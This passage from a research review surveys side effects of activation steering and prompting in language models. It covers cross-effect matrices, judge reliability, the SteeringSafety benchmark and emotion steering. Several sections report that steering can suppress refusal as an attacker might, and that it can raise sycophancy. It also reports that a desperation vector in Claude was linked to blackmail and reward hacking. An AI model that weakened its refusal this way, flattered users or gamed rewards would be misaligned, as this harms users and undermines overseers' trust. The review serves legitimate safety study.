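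The contrast between 64% and 10% probably overstates the difference. Each matrix entry averages over many answers, which removes most of the noise, whereas the unsteered figure comes from the scores of individual answers. The unsteered analysis also puts all behaviours on the same scale, while the 64% gives more weight to behaviours whose scores change a lot. A second measure, with every measured behaviour on the same scale, counts how many patterns of equal size would spread the variance as widely as the real ones do. The count is 4.6 to 4.9 in the three matrices, 23 to 26 after their entries are randomly shuffled, and 29 to 32 in the unsteered text. The variance in the matrices is therefore concentrated in a few patterns, though less than the 64% suggests.

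In such a pattern, the judge model is probably responding to what longer answers contain, such as examples and suggestions, and not just to their length. Length could matter because vectors that push toward elaboration also lengthen answers, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94, and judge models may favour long answers whatever they contain. To test this, Ong and colleagues first tried to predict every side effect from how much the vector lengthens answers and how much the measured behaviour's score depends on length in unsteered text. These two measures explained 11% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 17% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. They then subtracted the part predicted by length from every score and rebuilt the matrices. The leading pattern remained, and its share of the variance rose to between 71% and 76%.

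In each model, between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects come mostly from something other than the elaborate–terse pattern, and at least 80% keep their direction after the pattern's contribution is removed. Across all behaviours, the pattern accounts for about 70% of the total squared size of the significant effects. For four core safety behaviours, the share is only 41% in Gemma-3-4B and 43% in Gemma-3-12B, though it reaches 60% in Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping answers at a constant level of detail would therefore remove many side effects but leave a good part of the changes in safety.

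### Ruling out other explanations

A large enough push in any direction might disturb a model and change its scores. Ong and colleagues tested this with a random-direction control, pushing with a random vector at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The judged scores changed by only about 0.007 points, far less than the smallest side effect they could detect. They ran the control on just six entries of the matrix, with one random seed, which would be thin evidence alone, but the result agrees with Sharma and colleagues' results with random planes, described earlier. Even with more runs, the control could not show whether a side effect comes from the trait itself or from some other difference between the examples used to extract its vector, because a random vector contains no such confounds.

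The measured side effects could also reflect chance in the choice of prompts. To test this, Ong and colleagues split the prompts into two halves, built a matrix of effects from each, and compared the order of the effects by size and direction. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same direction in the other. The overall pattern is therefore reproducible, but finer details are not. In Gemma-3-4B, differences in a side effect from one prompt set to another had a correlation of only 0.28 between the halves. Both halves also used the same vectors and the same judge, so an error in either would appear in both and look like a successful replication.

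Every number in the matrices comes from the judge, Gemma-4-31B, which belongs to the same family as two of the steered models. Ong and colleagues therefore had a second judge from another family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescore part of the material. Over 34,840 scores, the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.93. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on a quirk of Gemma models, but both judges could still share a mistake.

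*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes two such mistakes in a different setting, the grading of student essays. The first is severity, the tendency to give consistently low or high scores. Twelve language models graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient model differed by 219 points on average. Severity matters little for a cross-effect matrix, because taking half a point off every answer doesn't change the slope of the line through the scores.

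The second mistake, halo, is more serious. It occurs when a general impression of a text affects the scores for its separate qualities. If steering made an answer look more impressive overall, a judge with a strong halo would raise its scores for empathy, thoroughness and caution together, and the matrix would show side effects that did not occur. In Sunkavalli's test, requesting each score in a separate call cut the halo by half. Ong and colleagues score each behaviour separately, but the remaining halo could still produce some false side effects and strengthen the apparent elaborate–terse pattern. Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Sunkavalli's work is a single-author preprint about essays, and the size of these errors in scores of chatbot behaviour is unknown.

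The comparison with human ratings is the weakest part of Ong and colleagues' study. They selected 15 behaviours, including those involved in the largest side effects. For each behaviour, one author rated 20 answers by correcting ratings drafted by a language model, without seeing the judge's scores. The corrected ratings may therefore resemble the judge's scores more than independent ratings would. Only four behaviours met the standard Ong and colleagues had set, a rank correlation of 0.70: detecting harmful intent (1.00), empathy (0.99), simplicity for novices (0.87) and use of analogies (0.81). The lowest correlation was 0.30.

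The 11 behaviours that fell short include initiative and giving examples. One or the other appears in six of the nine largest side effects listed for Gemma-3-4B, and both are central to the elaborate–terse pattern. Twenty answers are too few to show that the judge is unreliable, since a true correlation of 0.7 could appear as anything from about 0.4 to 0.9 in a sample of that size. But for most of these behaviours, there is no good evidence yet that people would see the same changes. The results are best read as a reliable description of how judge models score the answers.

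### Style words in prompts

Activation steering forces a model's activations away from their normal values, and this could be what causes side effects. If so, asking for a style in plain words should avoid them. Cho and colleagues tested this with style words that developers use. They collected the words from prompts in 127 papers on conversational agents from 2023 to 2025, kept those that appeared at least five times, and merged near-synonyms. This left twelve: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient.

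GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct then answered the opening messages of 200 conversations, half from requests to chatbots and half from everyday dialogue. For each message and style word, the model wrote five answers under an instruction to be, for example, concise or friendly. It also wrote one neutral answer without a style word. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, compared each styled answer with the neutral one and had to choose which was more concise, which was more expert, and so on for all twelve styles.

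The style words mostly worked as intended, but they also changed other styles. In one of the clearest cases, described earlier, "concise" made answers less expert. It reduced helpfulness slightly more, with concise answers winning only 23.2% of comparisons on helpfulness. As in the cross-effect matrices, the styles split largely by answer length. Answers were typically longer than the neutral answer in over 70% of comparisons for "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert", and in fewer than 21% for "concise" and "efficient".

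The effects were not always mutual here either. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66.0%, while asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Cho and colleagues suggest that expert answers tend to be efficient anyway, whereas forcing an answer to be efficient makes it less deep. Side effects were generally stronger in everyday dialogue than in task requests. They also varied by model, and on task requests they were weak in GPT-5-mini but strong in Qwen3-8B.

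These results depend on scores from an 8B judge that was also one of the models tested. But plain requests produced the same broad trade-off between elaborate and terse answers as activation steering did, in different models and with a different scoring method. The trade-off therefore probably comes from how language models associate styles with each other, rather than from activation steering itself.

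Fine-tuning and prompting also have more basic side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B express a chosen concept, including prompts, fine-tuning and many forms of activation steering. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction, and its fluency. The next table shows some of the changes in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over 50 concepts. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, and A-PSR is a learned steering method that adjusts its strength from token to token.

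| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Every method lost some relevance, but a carefully written prompt lost the least. Difference of means, the method behind the cross-effect matrices, lost almost as much relevance as it gained in expression of the concept. Yang and colleagues also combined eleven side effects on language quality, capabilities, safety and reliability into one score. In both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompt also had a larger combined side effect. This ranking depends on weighting the eleven measures equally, and some methods beat prompting on particular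 capabilities. Still, it is fair to conclude that every kind of intervention has side effects, and that those of activation steering tend to be worse than those of prompting.

### Attempts to repair the damage

If asking for conciseness weakens expertise, a developer might try to restore it. Cho and colleagues chose five pairs of styles with strong side effects and tried two repairs, which were asking for both styles in the prompt and adding a steering vector for the weakened style. The table gives win rates against the neutral answer in percent, first for the originally requested style and then for the weakened one.

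| Requested / weakened style | Model | Requested: no repair | Both in prompt | Steering | Weakened: no repair | Both in prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | Llama-3-8B | 81.2 | 48.2 | 36.7 | 28.1 | 70.9 | 66.0 |
| Efficient / helpful | Llama-3-8B | 53.2 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Curious / empathetic | Llama-3-8B | 82.2 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 43.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
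| Engaging / impartial | Qwen3-8B | 98.2 | 99.0 | 94.8 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Polite / efficient | Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 44.0 | 64.1 | 45.9 |

Both repairs raised the weakened style in all five pairs. For curious, engaging and polite answers, the requested style survived or became stronger. For the two styles that call for short answers, the repair cancelled the requested style. For example, adding "concise" to a request for expertise had almost no effect on Llama-3-8B. When asked to be both concise and expert, its answers won on conciseness in 48.2% of comparisons and on expertise in 70.9%, compared with 47.9% and 70.9% when asked only to be expert. Reversing the order of the two words did not solve the problem.

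Steering appears to have reduced conciseness even more than prompting did, but this comparison is hard to interpret. According to the paper's main text, the prompt still included the original style instruction during steering, but the algorithm in the appendix uses a neutral prompt. If the appendix is right, the answers were less concise simply because the prompt didn't include an instruction to be concise. Cho and colleagues also added each vector at a single fixed strength. A lower strength might have restored some of the expertise with less loss of conciseness.

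### What a small test set would miss

Most developers who steer a model will not score 67 behaviours. Suppose a developer steers Gemma-3-4B and then checks five of the other 66 behaviours, chosen at random. A typical steered behaviour has 22 side effects, so the developer has about a 12% chance of finding none of them. For the detection of harmful intent, which has only 9 side effects, the chance of finding none is about 47%. Even a developer who finds some of the 22 will usually find only one or two. These figures assume that every side effect is large enough for the developer's test to detect, which is optimistic.

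A test with fewer prompts can detect only larger changes. With 96 prompts, Ong and colleagues could detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a test with 16 equally variable prompts would miss changes smaller than roughly 0.25 to 0.28 points. More than half of the significant side effects in each model are smaller than that.

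The kind of prompt used in testing matters as much as the number of prompts. In *Persona Matters*, steering considerably changed the quality of answers about literature but had almost no effect on answers to factual questions about cell membranes. A developer who tested only the factual questions would have concluded that the personas were harmless. Testing in only one language can also hide side effects. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B in English, the language of the training examples, and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. When they steered with the difference of means, the concept appeared just as strongly in the new languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods they compared, including both prompting methods.

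A test that covers only a few kinds of side effect can also make the wrong method look better. A-PSR beats prompting on the three-part AxBench score described earlier, but it is no longer clearly better when the comparison also includes knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety.

Even the cross-effect matrices miss some side effects. They cover behaviours that a judge can recognise in an answer, but not whether the model still solves mathematics problems or resists deliberate attempts to get around its safety training. Fitting a straight line also hides any change that goes the same way at both ends of the steering range. Suppose an answer scores 2.5 for clarity without steering, 2.4 after a weak push in either direction and 2.0 after a strong one. The best-fitting line is flat, so the matrix records no side effect, although steering made the answers less clear in both directions. Ong and colleagues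 tested for curvature and found it in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The curves were mostly slight, but a developer who plans to push in only one direction would do better to compare steered answers directly with unsteered ones.

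## Which social, moral and safety traits shift when another is steered?

The cross-effect matrices mostly describe how an answer is written, such as whether it gives examples or keeps to the question. For safety, it matters more whether steering makes a model flatter users, repeat stereotypes or answer harmful requests. Siu and colleagues measured these changes with SteeringSafety, a benchmark built from 18 datasets. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the five methods mentioned earlier, then ran the rest of the benchmark to see what else had changed.

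### Nine areas and two formulas

The datasets cover nine areas, which the paper calls perspectives.

| Area | What the tests cover | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining clearly harmful requests | 858 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, or answering when the text is contradictory or lacks the answer | 474 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Stating unsupported facts | 1,000 |
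| Implicit bias | Relying on demographic stereotypes | 1,000 |
| Explicit bias | Agreeing with toxic statements about demographic groups | 900 |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations | 439 |
| Reasoning | Simple questions, expert-level questions, questions about long documents | 1,128 |
| Epistemic integrity | Believing common misconceptions, changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 900 |
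| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas, political opinions | 1,500 |

Siu and colleagues steered toward five aims, one at a time. Four were to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. The fifth was to suppress refusal, as an attacker might, which shows what else changes when a model loses that safeguard.

For each aim, they extracted vectors from 40% of the relevant examples, chose the layer and steering strength on another 10%, and tested on the remaining half. In the standard setting, they rejected any combination that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit.

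Two formulas summarise the results. Let y be the unsteered model's score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and let y′ be the steered model's score. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining headroom that steering gains, averaged over the datasets for the steered trait:

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

If steering raises a score from 0.80 to 0.90, it closes half the gap to the maximum of 1, so effectiveness is 0.5. The same gain from a starting score of 0.20 gives an effectiveness of 0.125. When the aim is to suppress refusal, the score y is the share of harmful requests the model answers.

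Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

If three other scores change by +0.02, −0.04 and −0.20, entanglement is 0.118, or 11.8 percentage points, while the average size of the three changes is 8.7 points. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight and prevents rises and falls from cancelling out.

Siu and colleagues deliberately did not divide these changes by the headroom. If they had, a rise from 99% to 100% would count as much as a rise from 0% to 100%, because each uses all the available headroom. With raw changes, a reader can judge directly how much a side effect would matter in practice. However, this puts effectiveness and entanglement on different scales. If one score rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and every other score changes by 0.05, effectiveness is 0.5 and entanglement is 0.05. Dividing one by the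 other, as the paper does to compare methods, gives a ratio of 10, even though all the scores changed by the same amount.

### Which areas change most

The next table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined over the five methods and three models, with the share that comes from changes for the worse in brackets. It leaves out political opinions because there is no agreement on whether a shift to the left or right is better. The last row therefore covers only moral dilemmas.

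| Affected area | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination steered | Bias steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral dilemmas | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

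Social behaviours and moral judgement changed most, whichever trait was steered, and reasoning hardly changed. Of the 990 scores behind the table, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. Changes for the worse make up 84.3% of the total entanglement, so they were larger on average as well as more common.

Suppressing refusal had by far the largest side effect, which was on social behaviours. Sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation both became significantly worse. This may be partly because the methods changed refusal much more than they changed hallucination or bias. Bias steering, for example, never gained as much as 20% of the headroom.

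In a benchmark of about 280 experiments, the largest deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%, but the typical change was far smaller. The social scores are among the least certain in the benchmark. GPT-4o judged them, and in earlier work its agreement with human annotators on these tests averaged 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For refusal and extrinsic hallucination, agreement was 0.92 and 0.86 in human checks of 100 answers each. Siu and colleagues therefore advise reading the social results as trends rather than precise measurements.

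Another problem is that the social tests are small, with only about 110 prompts each. If steering changes the verdict on 10 of 110 answers, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse, the score will typically move by about 3 points. On a reasoning test with 500 questions, the same rate of random changes would typically move the score by only 1.3 points. Random changes could therefore account for much of the 4.2 and 3.7 points in the social row, and for some of the contrast with reasoning. They cannot account for the 12.9 points under refusal suppression, where nearly all of the change was for the worse.

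The results on moral dilemmas are firmer, because that test has 750 prompts and at least 90% of the entanglement was harmful for every aim. Suppressing refusal lowered moral judgement by up to 26%, but its effects on moral judgement and explicit bias depended heavily on the model, ranging from severe in Llama-3.1-8B to negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B. A model steered to answer harmful requests therefore doesn't necessarily become more prejudiced or worse at telling right from wrong.

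None of the five methods is a random-direction control, so a drop in moral judgement could in principle come from general disruption rather than from the trait being steered. This is a concern mainly where the unsteered model scores well, because almost any disturbance will then lower the score. Ong and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues steered in random directions as a control and found almost no effect. Their results make general disruption a less likely explanation, but they used other tests and mostly other models.

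### Steering with harmless aims

Steering for harmless aims has also been reported to weaken refusal. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against intrinsic hallucination, the model refused fewer harmful requests, became far more biased in its explicit statements and did worse on the moral dilemmas. This happened even though they used a variant of the method that steers only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. The case is not typical, since steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than one point on average in the table. But the unsteered models refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, so refusal had plenty of room to weaken, and a small average change does not rule out a large drop in a particular model.

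Steering toward better moral judgement barely improved Qwen-2.5-7B, improved Gemma-2-2B moderately, and raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by up to 21.2%. Two of the methods also made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to contradict a supplied text, but more likely to state unsupported facts, and they increased both kinds of bias. Bias rose even though moral judgement improved, so it would be risky to infer the direction of a side effect from the names of the traits.

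The political results are just as hard to anticipate. In this test, the model must agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion. Steering against hallucination shifted answers by as much as 25% to the right and 28% to the left, compared with the same model's answers without steering. Steering to reduce intrinsic hallucination worked in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it moved Gemma left and Llama right, even though being faithful to a source text favours neither side.

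Steered models often failed to choose either political opinion in the required form. In the standard setting, 66.7% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% of those from Gemma-2-2B were invalid. Siu and colleagues therefore ignored the written answers and recorded which of the two options the model gave a higher probability. The political shifts are better evidence about the model's internal preferences than about what it would write in a conversation, and they do not show that users would see its politics change. The invalid answers may matter more in practice than the political shifts, because the steered model often did not follow a simple instruction.

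Steering that barely changes its target trait can still change other traits. Bias steering had little effect on bias, but it changed hallucination rates in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B in ways that were hard to predict. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods meant to reduce hallucination made it worse overall on the test questions. Reducing one kind of bias could also worsen the other.

### Different methods, different side effects

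The choice of method also affects which traits change. The two methods in the earlier example both made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to state unsupported facts, but one reduced contradictions of the supplied text and the other increased them. The first takes its vector from the main axis of variation and applies it to every token. The second uses a difference of means from multiple-choice questions and applies the vector only to tokens after the user's instruction.

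Across both kinds of hallucination, the first method had an effectiveness-to-entanglement ratio of 1.76 in this model, compared with 0.79 for the second. The first also improved some social behaviours. In Gemma-2-2B, however, it made hallucination worse, giving a ratio of −0.79, so it is not a generally better method.

Some patterns do hold across model sizes within one family. Siu and colleagues repeated the standard experiments on Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and at every size, suppressing refusal affected social behaviours more than any other area. They also cite research in which training on human feedback made models more sycophantic, so other interventions may easily disturb social behaviours too. However, the largest model they tested had only 8B parameters.

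The low figure for reasoning, below 2 points on average for every aim, comes only from short answers. On the multiple-choice tests, the models had to answer with a single token and could not write out intermediate steps. On the open-ended tests, they wrote at most 64 tokens. Steering could affect long chains of reasoning in ways these tests would not detect.

Scores also changed little on a separate test of questions about long documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest gain and the largest loss were both 6.1 points, or 11 of the 180 questions, so there is no sign of a consistent loss of ability.

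### Steering emotions

A developer might want a tutoring program to sound pleased when a student succeeds, or a game character to sound angry. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes have side effects. They used prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors to steer Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B toward emotions such as joy, anger and fear, and toward the Big Five personality traits.

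Steering models toward joy made them less robust on tests designed to draw out factual errors, less careful about privacy, and more biased in their preferences. Steering them toward anger made them more toxic but also more resistant to leaking information. Steering toward a pleasant emotion is therefore not necessarily safe. Garbled text is unlikely to explain these results, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues excluded methods whose answers scored below 4 out of 5 for fluency.

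They also checked in more than one way whether the emotion itself had changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at every layer produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of open-ended answers, but when the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one only 1.7% of the time. Adding a different vector at two middle layers gave 74.6% on the open-ended answers and 98.6% on the list. A researcher who examined only the open-ended answers would have judged the two interventions about equally effective.

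Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, examined how emotion directions relate to each other and to conduct. Psychologists often place emotions on two dimensions, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). Sun and colleagues looked for matching directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in three steps:

1. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 27 emotions, using texts that people had labelled with that emotion and texts labelled as neutral.
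2. They asked the model to rate the name of each emotion for valence and arousal.
3. They used regression to find the two directions along which the positions of the emotion vectors best matched the ratings, and made these directions perpendicular.

They then steered along the two directions while the model answered neutral questions or continued neutral stories. Separate programs scored the emotional tone of the text from 1 to 5. Steering toward higher arousal raised the arousal score by up to 0.50 and barely affected valence. Steering toward pleasantness raised valence by 0.75 but also raised arousal by 0.49. Steering toward unpleasantness lowered valence by 0.73 and raised arousal by 0.22.

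The directions are perpendicular, yet steering still produced a side effect in the text. Sun and colleagues point out that people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language, so some of the increase may be inherent in strong emotion. Arousal rose with steering in either direction, but a straight-line fit, like the one behind the cross-effect matrices, would record an increase of only 0.27 from one end to the other.

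Raising arousal made all three models more sycophantic on three sycophancy benchmarks, and lowering it made them less so. Steering arousal also changed refusal. The changes in sycophancy and refusal would be side effects for someone who only wants livelier prose.

Sun and colleagues compared these results with steering along nine sets of random directions, which had almost no effect on either behaviour, so general disruption is an unlikely cause of the results. However, three of the nine sets reportedly lay in the same plane as valence and arousal. This is puzzling because most directions in that plane contain a good deal of arousal and should have had some effect.

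The arousal direction may also not closely match what people mean by arousal. When Sun and colleagues compared the model's readings for 44,728 English words with human ratings, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They argue that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack, and the rise in the arousal of the steered text supports this explanation. Still, the direction may encode something else that affects sycophancy, just as a politeness vector can encode answer length.

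Sun and colleagues propose that steering changes behavior by making certain words more or less likely. For example, refusals often contain apologetic words, while compliant answers often begin with words such as "sure", and these two groups of words differ in emotional tone. A small change in the probability of an opening word could then affect the whole answer.

### Emotions in Claude

The closest evidence for a frontier model comes from Anthropic's 2026 research on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), an independent critique of that research, Anthropic's researchers identified 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. The representations followed the emotional tone of a conversation and influenced the model's answers.

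When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude with emotion vectors, its behavior also changed. Vectors for positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing them made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher. The vector for desperation was linked to blackmail and to reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it as intended.

The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness may occur because harshness is a separate trait that happens to change along with sycophancy. Or the vectors may represent something like general warmth, with flattery at one end and harshness at the other, in which case no strength of the same vector would remove the flattery and leave the warmth intact. The overlap between warm and sycophantic examples described earlier makes the second explanation plausible, but it does not establish which explanation is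 correct for Claude.

In Claude, the vector for calm was among those linked to more sycophancy, but in the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, moving toward the calm end of the arousal direction reduced sycophancy. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, and the pleasantness could be what matters in Claude. Still, a developer could not safely assume that making a model calmer will affect sycophancy the same way in Claude and the open-weight models.

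The critique accepts that the representations modulate Claude's output but disputes whether they are emotions. It finds no sign of the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that accompany emotions in animals and people. It also notes that human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, while the representations found in Claude are consistent. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. The side effects on sycophancy and harshness matter to users whether or not "emotion" is the right word for their cause.

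## Why does a stronger push damage fluency and capability?

Most of the side effects described so far appeared in readable text because researchers limited the steering strength to keep it readable. As the strength increases, the steered trait usually grows at first, then levels off or weakens. Meanwhile, the answers become less fluent, wander from the question and finally turn into repetition or nonsense.

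### The dose-response curve

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each prompt, the researchers took two ready-made answers that differed in the trait, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their sum, so it falls when the model shifts probability to other text, including gibberish.

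Suppose the favourable review has a probability of 0.006 and the unfavourable one 0.002. Preference is ln(0.006/0.002) = 1.10, and utility is ln(0.008/0.992) = −4.82. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0005, preference rises to 1.79 but utility falls to −5.65. The favourable review is now six times as likely as the unfavourable one, up from three times, but the model is less likely to write either.

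In both models, preference rose in a nearly straight line at low strengths, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined with a push in either direction. Fine-tuning produced similarly shaped curves, so the trade-off is not limited to steering vectors. However, the utility measure is narrow, because a fluent third review would lower it just as gibberish does.

When a judge model scores the answers a model writes, the trait score can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found this inverted U in Llama-3.1-8B. The two curves probably differ because the researchers measured the trait differently. A model can strongly prefer one finished review to another and still write something too garbled for a judge to recognise as favourable.

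The steering strength at which text breaks down depends on where the researcher adds the vector. The next table gives results from Banayeeanzade and colleagues for steering emotions in Llama-3.1-8B, with fluency and coherence rated from 1 to 5.

| Layers steered | Strength | Answers showing the emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 and 17 | 3.0 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
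| 16 and 17 | 5.0 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| All | 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| All | 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the last two rows, raising the strength by less than half made the emotion much easier to recognise but ruined the text. A researcher who chose the strength by looking only at the emotion would have picked the one that gave the worst answers in the table.

A researcher who counts only coherent answers can mistake broken text for safe behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested 313 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. At a steering strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent and one was misaligned. Only 63 answers were coherent at a strength of 3, and only four at 5. At the highest strength, therefore, at most four answers could count as misaligned, however harmful the model's tendencies had become.

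The damage also depends on the direction of the push. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), amplifying a trait in Qwen2.5-7B destroyed coherence more abruptly and at lower strengths than suppressing it did. This may be because suppression moves the answers toward neutral text, which the model writes even without steering.

The damage can be small at a moderate strength. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models toward particular human values, raised perplexity only from 13.98 to 16.05.

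### Losses across fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak show how large the damage can be. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours by applying difference-of-means vectors at layer 15. For comparison, they prompted the same model and a GPT-4-series model to adopt those behaviours. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. The two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The steered model often exhibited the behaviour instead of answering the user's question, or repeated itself.

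These averages are weak evidence of what a careful developer would get. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 but do not state which ones went into the averages. Both scores approached zero at the high end, so a developer who chose the best strength for each behaviour would probably lose less.

Some kinds of behaviour degraded more than others. The table shows the average trait scores for the four kinds for which Bas and Novak give numbers.

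| Kind of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering changes a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie might make the answers sound more like a scientist's, but it does not add facts about her life. A prompt that names her lets the model use whatever it has learned about her.

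The explanation is plausible, but the paper's results conflict. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and formatting styles reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the public figures did badly in both analyses, and their answers also lost quality early, so their poor performance is the safest result to rely on.

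For one persona, a vegan, vectors computed from more examples could steer the model at higher strengths before the text collapsed. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector, which would send less of a strong push in irrelevant directions.

### Choosing a strength for personality

Developers have to decide how much ability to give up for a stronger trait. Courtis and Hu (2026) express this choice as a formula in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B toward the Big Five traits with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. For each trait, they selected the features that differed most between texts high and low in it, then pushed the activation at layer 19 along several of them at once.

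They then searched for the settings with the highest combined score:

Score = trait expression − 0.5 × (relative loss on MMLU)

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Trait expression is the similarity between the model's text and reference texts that show the trait. If a push gives a trait expression of 0.80 and lowers the MMLU score by 10%, the combined score is 0.75. If a stronger push gives a trait expression of 0.84 but lowers the MMLU score by 30%, the combined score is 0.69.

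For all five traits, the combined score rose with steering strength and then fell steeply. It peaked at about 15 for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and close to 20 for neuroticism and openness. In sample texts for neuroticism, the model wrote anxiously about paying bills at a strength of 10. At 20, it wrote short, flat sentences about taking things one step at a time, and at 30 it produced disconnected fragments about "the assistant".

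Courtis and Hu plot only the combined score, so their curves don't show whether a drop comes from lost knowledge or lost trait expression. They say the steep fall usually came from a loss of coherence, which lowers both. The position of each peak depends on the weight of 0.5 given to knowledge. A developer who cared more about knowledge would choose a larger weight and probably a weaker push.

### Activations outside the normal range

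According to the usual explanation for the damage, the later layers adjust during training to the activations that the earlier layers produce from real text. Those activations occupy only a small part of the available space, and researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a curved surface inside a larger space. A strong push can move an activation off this surface, where training never shaped how the later layers respond. In terms of Goodhart's law, this would be an extremal failure, in which a relationship that holds in the normal range no longer holds outside it.

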